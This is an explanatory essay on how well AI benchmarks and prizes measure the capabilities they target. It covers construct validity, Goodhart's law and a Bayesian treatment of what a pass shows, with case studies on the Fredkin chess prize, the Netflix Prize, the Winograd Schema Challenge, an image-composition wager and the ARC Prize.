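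Sometimes the people using a test don't need to know what ability it measures. For example, an employer might use a test of moving blocks around only to predict who will do well in a job, and the test serves that purpose if its scores predict job performance.

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. That is enough to predict sweaty palms. But if a psychologist says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, somebody could reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

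The psychologist then needs evidence that would differ depending on whether the test measures anxiety or ambition. In the example, the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense the person is, and with an established anxiety scale. If the test measured ambition, the scores should correlate with career aims, but they show almost no such correlation. No single result is conclusive, but together they make anxiety the better explanation.

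In their review of AI benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that only 53 per cent of articles presented evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, which is the extent to which it measures the capability it is meant to measure.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two main threats to construct validity. One is that the test covers too little of the ability, as the phone maker's 10,000 photographs would if they all showed faces in daylight. The other is that something irrelevant affects the scores. Difficult language can lower scores on a test of subject knowledge by making it partly a reading test. Scores can also be raised by clues in the questions or by material that some people already know. Messick's example is a sight-reading test that uses a piece the performer has practised. Messick adds that the familiarity may be deliberate or inadvertent,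 and the score is too high either way. In AI, such clues are called shortcuts, and prior exposure to the test material is called contamination.

Messick also held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. This helps explain how Feynman's prize could both succeed and disappoint. Looking through a microscope was a valid way to check that a motor was tiny and that it turned, but a poor way to find out whether anyone had invented a new technique.

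### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed Goodhart's law in 1975. In his original wording, a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that central banks in several countries had adopted monetary measures as targets, and that in most cases the relationship between the measure and inflation then broke down. The better-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's article about the auditing of British universities.

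A test can have poor construct validity before anyone has tried to do well on it. Goodhart's law describes how a good test can get worse. In the typical sequence that *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes, researchers check a score against a few existing systems and find that it tracks quality well. Others then build new systems mainly to raise the score, and the original check no longer covers the systems in use.

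The chest X-ray questions had a construct validity problem, because their wording gave away answers from the start. Goodhart's law applies if high scores on a programming benchmark used to reflect good programming but now reflect heavy practice on very similar problems. The motor prize doesn't fit the law very well, because the law is about reliable measures that stop being reliable, and nobody had ever established that a small enough motor was a reliable sign of a new technique.

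Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways the relationship between score and quality can fail. The simplest requires no bad behaviour. If every score is a mixture of quality and luck, picking the highest scores also selects for luck. The company with 20 private runs has this problem even if it is honest. The relationship may also break down at extreme scores, where nobody has checked it. Someone may change the score directly, like a teacher altering grades, or people with other goals may exploit it.

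Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is probably too sweeping. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies mathematically how the harm from optimizing a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In one example, optimizing the measure too far does harm when very large gaps are relatively common.

### How much does a pass show?

Each of the seven routes lets some systems pass without the intended capability. How much this matters depends on how many of them pass compared with the systems that do have it. Let p be the share of all systems that have the capability, known as the prior because it describes the position before the test. Let s be the pass rate for systems that have the capability, and r the pass rate for those that lack it. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, then gives:

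chance that a passer has the capability = ps / (ps + (1 − p)r)

The proportion of passing systems that have the intended capability is the share of all systems that have it and pass, divided by the share that pass for any reason.

Cronbach and Meehl already had something like s in mind when they wrote that people with an attribute will act in a certain way in a certain situation "with a stated probability". The formula also includes r, the chance that people without the attribute will act the same way.

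Suppose 1,000 systems take a test and 200 of them have the capability, so p is 0.2. The table shows the results for four different tests.

| Test | s | r | s/r | Capable systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance that a passer is capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 180 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Test with a shortcut | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 180 | 400 | 0.31 |
| Harder test | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 60 | 8 | 0.88 |
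| Harder test with leaked answers | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

With the shortcut, 180 capable systems still pass, but 400 incapable ones now pass too, so a pass raises the chance that a system is capable from 0.2 to only 0.31.

For a given prior, the result depends only on the ratio s/r, because a pass multiplies the odds that a system is capable by s/r. Before the test, those odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A pass on the good test raises them to 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, which is a probability of 0.82.

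Making a test harder, a common response to a suspicious result, helps only if it raises s/r. The harder test in the third row fails most of the capable systems, but it is still the best of the four because it fails almost all the incapable ones. In the last row, the 40 incapable systems that pass have memorised the answers. Hard questions are no harder to memorise than easy ones, so the extra difficulty lowers the pass rate only for systems that work the answers out. A pass on this test is therefore weaker evidence of capability than a pass on the easier good test.

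Even a well-made hard test can miss many capable systems. On the harder test without leaked answers, 140 of the 200 capable systems fail, so failing is weak evidence that a system lacks the capability. A system that fails still has a 15 per cent chance of being capable, compared with 20 per cent before the test. On the good test, a system that fails has less than a 3 per cent chance of being capable.

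Nobody knows r in advance, but researchers can investigate it by entering a system that clearly lacks the capability, such as the airline agent that does nothing or the X-ray model that never sees an X-ray. If a system like that scores well, r could be high. But it is only one system, and r depends on what the real competitors are like.

Feynman's reasoning about the motor fits the same formula. The capability he hoped to see was a new technique for making small things. He was sure nobody could build the motor directly, so in effect he took r to be near zero. If r is exactly zero, the formula gives 1 for any prior, and a working motor proves that someone has a new technique.

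It would have been risky to rely on this even if Feynman had been nearly right about r, because new techniques are rare too, and the rarer a capability is, the higher s/r has to be for success to be good evidence of it. Suppose that one competitor in a thousand had a new technique that gave them an even chance of building the motor, and that each of the others had one chance in a thousand of building it by hand. The ratio s/r would be 500, far higher than for any test in the table, but only about one in three successful competitors would have used a new technique.

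The formula is limited because it treats a capability as something a system either has or lacks. Cronbach and Meehl thought that some attributes, such as amnesia, work this way, while others, such as cheerfulness, are matters of degree. Most AI capabilities are also matters of degree. A phone might recognise its owner in 90 per cent of new photographs, or 99 per cent, or 99.9 per cent, and somebody has to decide which rate counts as being able to recognise a face. Moving that cutoff changes p, s and r together. Wherever it is set, systems just below it will pass almost as often as systems just above it.

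Grading test items by difficulty reduces this problem. Duan and colleagues judged most of the 30 olympiad problems fairly easy by olympiad standards, with an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7. They built a larger set of 409 problems, each rated for difficulty by human users, to measure how hard a problem each method could solve.

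## Which AI prizes and wagers were won without what their sponsors wanted?

In four well-known AI contests, on chess, film ratings, pronouns and pictures, someone met the stated threshold and people then disagreed about what that showed.

### The Fredkin Prize for chess

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a $100,000 prize for the first program to defeat a reigning world chess champion, as Peterson (1997) reported in Science News. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won a smaller prize of $5,000 for the first machine to play at master level, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Five students at Carnegie Mellon University won another, of $10,000, in 1989 for Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue.

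Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won one game, drew two and lost three. Mental Floss' *A Brief History of Deep Blue, IBM's Chess Computer* notes that that win did not earn the prize, which required winning a match. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ points to 2½. Its builders, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, shared the prize money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

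Many researchers had wanted more from chess than a strong player. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod proposed that chess could do for AI what *Drosophila* had done for genetics. Geneticists had learned how heredity works in general by breeding this fruit fly, which is cheap to keep and reproduces quickly, and chess could likewise serve as a small and convenient case of thinking. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, liked the comparison, but in a draft dedicated to Kronrod's memory (McCarthy, 1989) he complained that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become more like a sport and a business. After the 1997 match, he wrote in a book review, *AI as Sport* (1997), that computer chess had developed much as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies to race.

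His complaint is easier to understand with a sketch of how such a program chooses a move. It lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, up to some depth. It scores each final position and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions worth +3 and −5 to White. After the second, Black can choose between +1 and 0. Black would choose −5 after the first move and 0 after the second, so White should play the second, even though only the first could lead to +3.

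The difficulty is the number of positions. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so each further move multiplies the total by about 35. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, which is roughly the average time for a move in a serious game. That is enough to check every line six moves deep (counting both players' moves) and about half of the lines at the seventh. Programs search deeper by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. In the example, a program that already knows the second move is worth 0 can drop the first as soon as it finds the reply worth −5. At best, this roughly doubles the depth.

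None of this was new in 1997. McCarthy (1989), in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, pointed out that most strong programs still relied mainly on ideas from the 1950s, and that Deep Thought needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat. McCarthy wanted to understand what the grandmaster was doing instead, and he thought some chess research had made progress on this. In a passage from his review that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes, he credits the computer scientist Barbara Liskov with showing that, for certain endgames, chess books teach the reader to tell whether one position is an improvement on another, rather than a complete procedure for winning.

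The builders replied that Deep Blue won through chess knowledge as well as speed. Campbell told AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that the team had doubled the machine's speed after the 1996 defeat and had also added much more knowledge about how to judge a position. They built this knowledge into special hardware, and Kasparov could no longer use the tricks that had worked the year before. IBM's web pages about the matches, however, denied that Deep Blue used AI at all. Korf's *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997) called this denial inaccurate and harmful to the field.

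Campbell's reply answers the charge that Deep Blue was only a fast calculator, but it does not answer McCarthy. The added knowledge was about chess, in chips that could do nothing else, and IBM retired the machine within months. Still, Fredkin's prize required a victory over the champion, and the winners achieved one. Kronrod, McCarthy and others in the field wanted to learn how people think, but the prize did not require that. The threshold was not too easy, either. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that only a year earlier he had told an AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

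Chess later contributed to more general methods, but without the prize. After the 2018 world championship, Kasparov noted in *Science* that a phone app could now be stronger than Deep Blue, and argued that chess still had a role as a laboratory for studying thought. His example was AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Deep Blue's reputation has also lasted. The Artificial Intelligence Journal gave its *AIJ Classic Paper Award 2023* (2023) to the article in which Campbell, Hoane and Hsu described the machine.

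### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix mainly posted DVDs to its members. It recommended films by predicting how many stars, from one to five, a member would give each film. Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to reduce the error in these predictions by 10 per cent, and released 100 million old ratings for teams to learn from.

The measure was the root mean squared error, or RMSE. To calculate it, a team squares the error in each prediction, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one prediction that is wrong by two stars counts as much as four that are wrong by one. The table shows two imaginary models predicting four ratings.

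| Film | Real rating | Model A | Model B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| RMSE | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Each model is wrong by one star on every film. But on the second and third films they are wrong in opposite directions, so averaging their predictions cancels those errors and cuts the RMSE by 29 per cent. Real models make much more similar mistakes and gain less from blending, but adding another model that errs a little differently nearly always helps a little.

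Netflix's own system had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the final test, so a 10 per cent improvement required a score of 0.8572. In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8567 by blending hundreds of models. A rival team got the same score but submitted its entry 20 minutes later. Netflix did not show teams their scores on this held-out test during the contest, so the winners really had predicted ratings 10 per cent better.

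Netflix never used the final blend of models that won its million-dollar prize, which Boykis, in the newsletter Normcore Tech, finds ironic, but it did use some of the earlier work. In 2007 it paid the leading team $50,000 for an improvement of 8.43 per cent, which took 107 models. Netflix's engineers picked the best two, matrix factorisation and a small neural network. Matrix factorisation describes each film and each member by a short list of numbers, such as how much comedy the film contains and how much the member likes comedy, and learns these numbers from the ratings. Together the two models had an RMSE of about 0.88, which gave roughly three-quarters of the improvement that eventually won the prize. The engineers adapted them to handle billions of ratings, and in 2015 Netflix was still using algorithms from the contest.

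To get the rest of the improvement, Netflix would have had to run and maintain hundreds more models, and it decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Predicting star ratings also became less important as members moved from DVDs to streaming. When Netflix mailed DVDs, a rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film. Once members streamed films, the company could see what they chose and whether they finished it.

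Even for DVDs, RMSE was an imperfect guide to good recommendations. Suppose a member would give a film one star. A model that lowers its prediction from 2.5 stars to 1.5 improves its RMSE, but the member sees no difference, because neither prediction would get the film recommended. Netflix's engineers met the same problem years later, when they found that the larger neural networks they had adopted could widen the gap between accuracy on old data and results with real members.

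Netflix therefore got much of what it wanted, but mostly before anyone met the threshold. Raising the improvement from 8.43 to 10 per cent took two more years and produced a system that Netflix did not want to run.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed this challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than conversation, in which a program can get by with evasions and jokes. The program must say what the pronoun refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. A person gets both right without effort, apparently by knowing how objects fit into containers.

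A Winograd schema is such a pair of sentences, identical except for a word or two. The examiner picks one of the pair at random, which defeats many simple tricks. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will say "the suitcase", which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". A program that relies on any other clue outside the changed word also has only a 50 per cent chance of being right.

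The changed word can still give the answer away, so Levesque also excluded schemas where it did. He rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills cannot be pregnant. He also rejected a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because it was going so fast. The words "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed only about three schemas an hour under these rules.

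Nuance, a speech software company, offered $25,000 for a program that scored 90 per cent, about the human score. Six systems entered the only contest, in 2016. The organisers began with 60 pronoun questions based on passages from books, which were easier to collect than true Winograd schemas. The best system got 58 per cent. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the examples already published, and did no better than chance on new ones.

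Nobody won the Winograd Schema Challenge's prize money, but programs scored above 90 per cent soon afterwards. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the results on a standard set of 273 sentences. A system of hand-written rules got 57 per cent in 2018. In May 2019 a language model got 72.5 per cent, and in November another got 90.1 per cent.

A language model can attempt these puzzles without special instructions about pronouns because it is trained to estimate how likely one word is to follow others. To solve the trophy sentence, a researcher replaces "it" with each noun and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "because the trophy is too large" or "because the suitcase is too large". The 2019 model that scored above 90 per cent was also trained on tens of thousands of similar puzzles that paid workers had written online.

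Some of the 273 sentences broke Levesque's rules. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The answer is easy to guess because people often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. An independent check found 37 such sentences. These alone cannot explain the high scores, because a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would get only about 57 per cent. Practice on similar puzzles doesn't explain everything either, since the language model GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent in 2020 without it. The sentences had been on the web for years by then, so GPT-3 may have scored higher because its training data included them.

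Two of the challenge's creators, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped write the 2022 verdict, although Levesque did not. They concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but had failed as a test of common sense. Part of their evidence was that models which chose the right noun often could not pick out the correct explanation for their choice. They also cited a study in which accuracy dropped sharply once researchers tightened the scoring and corrected for clues in the sentences. One way to tighten the scoring is to give credit only when a program solves both sentences of a pair. A program that gets 90 per cent of the sentences right, with each error in a different pair, solves only 80 per cent of the pairs.

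They thought the mistake was to assume that a machine must solve the puzzles as people do. Several colleagues had warned them. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one kind of puzzle without dealing with understanding at all. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, called it the sort of problem a smart graduate student could crack. Vid Kocijan, the verdict's first author, was a graduate student when he built the model that scored 72.5 per cent. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) likewise attributes the defeat to weaknesses that programs could exploit without human-level intelligence.

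In 2013 a researcher suggested making programs explain their answers, but the organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark the explanations. Requiring explanations would probably have delayed the defeat, though Kocijan and colleagues suspect that their paper would then have been about the difficulty of marking them.

This verdict is about what a score of 90 per cent proved in 2019, and it rests on models of that period. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the study with tighter scoring covered only models that had practised on labelled examples. The verdict shows that the puzzles could not settle whether a model had common sense. Language models have since become far more capable, and the verdict does not show that they can never acquire it.

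### The image-composition wager

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was trying to make pictures with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model. It was good at atmosphere but bad at composition. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this soon. A reader called Vitor disagreed, saying the failures showed that the model had no internal model of the world. Vitor thought the problem was "AI-complete", meaning that truly solving it would be as hard as solving all of AI.

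They bet $100 on five prompts. Besides the fox, these were a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, a raven with a key in its mouth and a farmer holding a red basketball, each with a setting and an artistic style. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail.

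The ten tries made this much easier than it sounds. A model that gets a typical picture right only one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries. It has about a 77 per cent chance of managing that on three or more of the five prompts, so it could probably win the bet.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen model had produced correct pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots, and he was lenient about whether one robot looked like a farmer.

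Readers objected, and Surge AI, which pays people to assess AI output, asked ten of these workers to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. They split evenly over the best llama, because some thought the object on its tail was a globe, not a bell. None thought any robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In January 2024 Surge tested DALL-E 3, which passed on two prompts. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Surge's founder, Chen, still expected Alexander to win by 2025, but asked how well such simple prompts measured a model's understanding of images.

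On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first attempt, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The writer Gwern, whom both bettors had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won. The result was much better than the terms required. A model right only one time in ten would get five first attempts right about once in 100,000 trials.

Vitor conceded, but complained in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander had announced the early victory without asking and that the two had never agreed to allow robots. Alexander apologised in the blog's *Open Thread 390*. Vitor admitted to having been somewhat too pessimistic about progress, but called the examples "a bit too easy" and still regarded composition as one of the main weaknesses of current AI.

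In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Marcus also accepted the result but disputed its meaning. He argued that OpenAI might have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years, and that success on a few known prompts does not show a general ability. GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear.

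The suspicion of contamination is weak, because Alexander and several readers found that GPT-4o did equally well on new prompts of similar difficulty. The point about generality is stronger, because GPT-4o did not get it quite right when Alexander gave it a longer prompt, in which a fox with a basketball under its arm reads a newspaper while a raven on its shoulder holds a key.

Davis, who had written the pronoun puzzles, ran a more systematic test of strange animals and body parts. In November 2024 ChatGPT failed on 11 of these prompts after three tries each. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that in July 2025 GPT-4o failed on only four of the 11, but also on one new prompt.

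The leading models have improved further since then. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle, with a police car chasing them. The model had also added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", which no one had requested. Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, found a different kind of error in a newer model's diagram of a bicycle, where the label for the rear brake pointed to a gear.

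Less advanced models still have trouble with composition. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that image models struggle with prompts that combine several objects, exact numbers and positions. The GenEval 2 benchmark has 800 prompts of increasing complexity. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) says researchers introduced it partly because models had nearly reached the maximum score on the original GenEval. *CAST* (2026) reports that two freely downloadable models had near-perfect scores on only 19 and 12 per cent of GenEval 2's prompts.

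The wager showed that Vitor's prediction about five short prompts was wrong, but it hardly tested the deeper claim. To test that, the two would have had to agree on how complicated a scene a model must draw to have "truly" solved composition, and then use prompts nobody had seen. The bet also set no conditions on how the model worked, so winning it could not show whether larger versions of the 2022 models would have been enough. GPT-4o counts against Vitor to some extent, since it can compose most simple scenes and nobody thinks it solved AI as a whole, though Vitor can reply that simple scenes were never the hard part.

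The table matches each case to the ways people meet thresholds without the intended capability. The wager has two rows because Alexander's two claims rested on very different evidence.

| Case | Threshold | Outcome | Main route | What the result left open or undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin Prize | Beat the world chess champion | Met in 1997 | Existing methods, at great expense | How people think about chess |
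| Netflix Prize | Cut prediction error by 10 per cent | Met in 2009 | Great expense, through blending hundreds of models | A complete system worth running |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 90 per cent correct | Passed in 2019, after the only contest | Shortcuts, possibly with some contamination | Whether the models had common sense |
| Image wager, 2022 claim | Three of five prompts, with ten tries each | Claimed, then withdrawn | Loose wording and many attempts | Reliable composition, even of simple scenes |
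| Image wager, 2025 win | The same | Met, with five out of five | None needed for simple scenes | Whether models could compose complicated scenes |

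## Can the ARC Prize tell general reasoning from expensive search?

Unlike the bet on pictures, the ARC Prize sets conditions on how the winning model works and what it costs to run. It rewards AI systems that solve small visual puzzles they have not seen before, and its organisers want to encourage general reasoning rather than costly trial and error. The AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and later founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop. The puzzles are now called ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability.

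### A small puzzle

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the puzzle format. Each puzzle has at least two worked examples, typically three, each pairing an input grid with an output grid. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a program receives as the digits 0 to 9. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to apply it to a test grid.

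Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than a real one, in which 0 means an empty cell.

| | Example 1 | becomes | Example 2 | becomes | Example 3 | becomes | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3 0 0 | 0 0 3 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 6 0 0 |
| Middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 5 5 0 | 0 5 5 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 2 7 0 | 0 2 7 | 8 4 0 |

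At least three rules fit example 1: rotating the grid a quarter turn clockwise, reflecting it from left to right, or sliding every coloured cell to the right until something stops it. Rotation would put the two 5s in example 2 in a column, so that rule is wrong. Reflection would turn 2 7 0 in example 3 into 0 7 2, so that rule is wrong too. Sliding fits all three examples, and the answer to the test is 0 0 6, 0 0 1, 0 8 4.

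Most people would notice that things slide. A program can get the same answer, and the same full marks, just by trying every operation in a list, then every sequence of two, then every sequence of three, and keeping whatever reproduces the examples. With 100 operations in the list, there are 10,000 sequences of two and a million sequences of three. If the puzzle had only the first two examples, reflection and sliding would both fit them, and the program could use one attempt on each.

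### Why Chollet wanted more than a score

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or with practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out several details, his formula takes a system that has reached some level of skill and averages this ratio over many tasks:

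difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator in Chollet's definition of intelligence is larger when a task differs more from anything the system has practised. Suppose that two systems each solve half of the puzzles, one after practising on 400 and the other on four million. By Chollet's definition the second system is much less intelligent, because it needed 10,000 times as much experience and the test probably differed less from what it had practised.

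The puzzles help keep prior knowledge equal. They rely only on ideas that children acquire very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and require no language or facts about the world. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

The ratio in the 2019 paper does not include computation. A program that tries a billion rules on three examples has had no more experience of the puzzle than a person who sees the rule at once. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots each score against its cost and describes intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Expensive search therefore fails a standard that the organisers added for the prize, but it does not clearly fail the 2019 paper's standard.

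### What the rules require

The grand prize required a score of at least 85 per cent on puzzles that competitors never see. ARC-AGI-2, the version in use since 2025, has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The organisers use one to test commercial models, which carries some risk of a leak because the puzzles are sent to other companies' computers. They keep the other entirely private for the final scoring.

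Competitors submit their programs to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Kaggle runs them on limited hardware with no internet connection, so an entry cannot pass the puzzles to a large commercial model. The organisers put the limit at $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

Winners must also publish their methods, which ARC Prize calls central to the spirit of the contest. In 2024 a team called MindsAI had the best score, 55.5 per cent by the figures in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), but kept its method private, so first place went to a team with 53.5 per cent. Publication lets other people find out how a winner did it, though it doesn't stop anyone from winning with an old method.

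### Scores and what they cost

The table gives the main results on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The cost for the larger version of o3 is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the smaller version's cost by how many times more computing the larger one used. The systems were not all tested on the same hidden puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
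|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Program search | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% | Not reported |
| 2024 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Within contest limits |
| December 2024 | o3, less computing | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3, more computing | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | About $4,600 |
| 2025 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
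| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Within contest limits |

The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations, like the sliding program above. Much of the relevant knowledge in such a program comes from the people who chose the operations. This approach dominated for the next three years, according to the organisers' report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models did worse. Chollet said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024) that their scores had risen from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024.

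The winning team in 2024 used test-time training, which adjusts a neural network on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. OpenAI's o3 came next. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. It was the first system in the table to pass 85 per cent, but it could not win the prize because OpenAI had not published the method and even the cheaper version cost about 65 times the contest limit.

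The larger version of o3 used 172 times as much computing as the smaller one and scored about 12 points higher, so the smaller version had already achieved most of the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* adds that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computing. So o3 had something besides more computing that earlier models lacked, although even the cheaper version, at $27 a puzzle, used a great deal of computing.

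Money mattered more for Poetiq, a company that built software around other companies' models. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that the software gets a model to write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, fixes its errors and combines several independent runs. Making many attempts helps, as it does with geometry proofs, because the software can test each program on the examples and discard most of the bad ones. Adding the software to Gemini 3 Pro raised the score by 23 points and multiplied the cost by about 38.

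Search can also be cheap. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solves 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. A low cost therefore doesn't prove that a system reasons instead of searching. The prize's limit excludes only searches that need a lot of computing.

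### The colours that nobody mentioned

A developer can also spend the money before the test, on training. The organisers found signs of this in late 2025 while checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. They gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours, but its written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those digits.

Those are the colours that ARC uses for 3 and 6. Standard computer terminal colour codes make 3 yellow and 6 cyan, so ARC's choice is not obvious. A model picking at random from ARC's ten colours would get both right about one time in 90. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the training data contained so much ARC material that the model could recognise the puzzles from their layout.

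This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but weaker evidence that its training data included the hidden puzzles. ARC puzzles and discussions of them are widely available online, and the organisers publish a training set for people to use. OpenAI had trained o3 on that set too. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether developers did this on purpose, or how much it helped.

They worry more about practice on a huge scale. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few hidden puzzles will be very different from all the practice puzzles. The hidden set still prevents a system from memorising answers, but it no longer guarantees that the rules are new to the system. In Chollet's ratio, experience has increased and difficulty has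 fallen, but neither change is visible in the score or the cost of the test run.

### Four teams pass 85 per cent

The organisers announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Four teams passed 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, Paktechstan, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 per cent and received the grand prize (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). The organisers had already decided to give that prize to the top score because this was the contest's last year for these puzzles (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*), but Chen also met the original threshold.

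Eleven months earlier, Chollet and colleagues had written that existing systems could reach the accuracy the prize required mostly through engineering, but that reaching it efficiently still depended on "fundamental science and new ideas". The entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the second claim little support. It scored 87 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Several AI agents write and test programs for each puzzle in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects the results and revises the answers. Frieder started from a freely available language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and compressed it to run on four graphics cards for twelve hours. He credits the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

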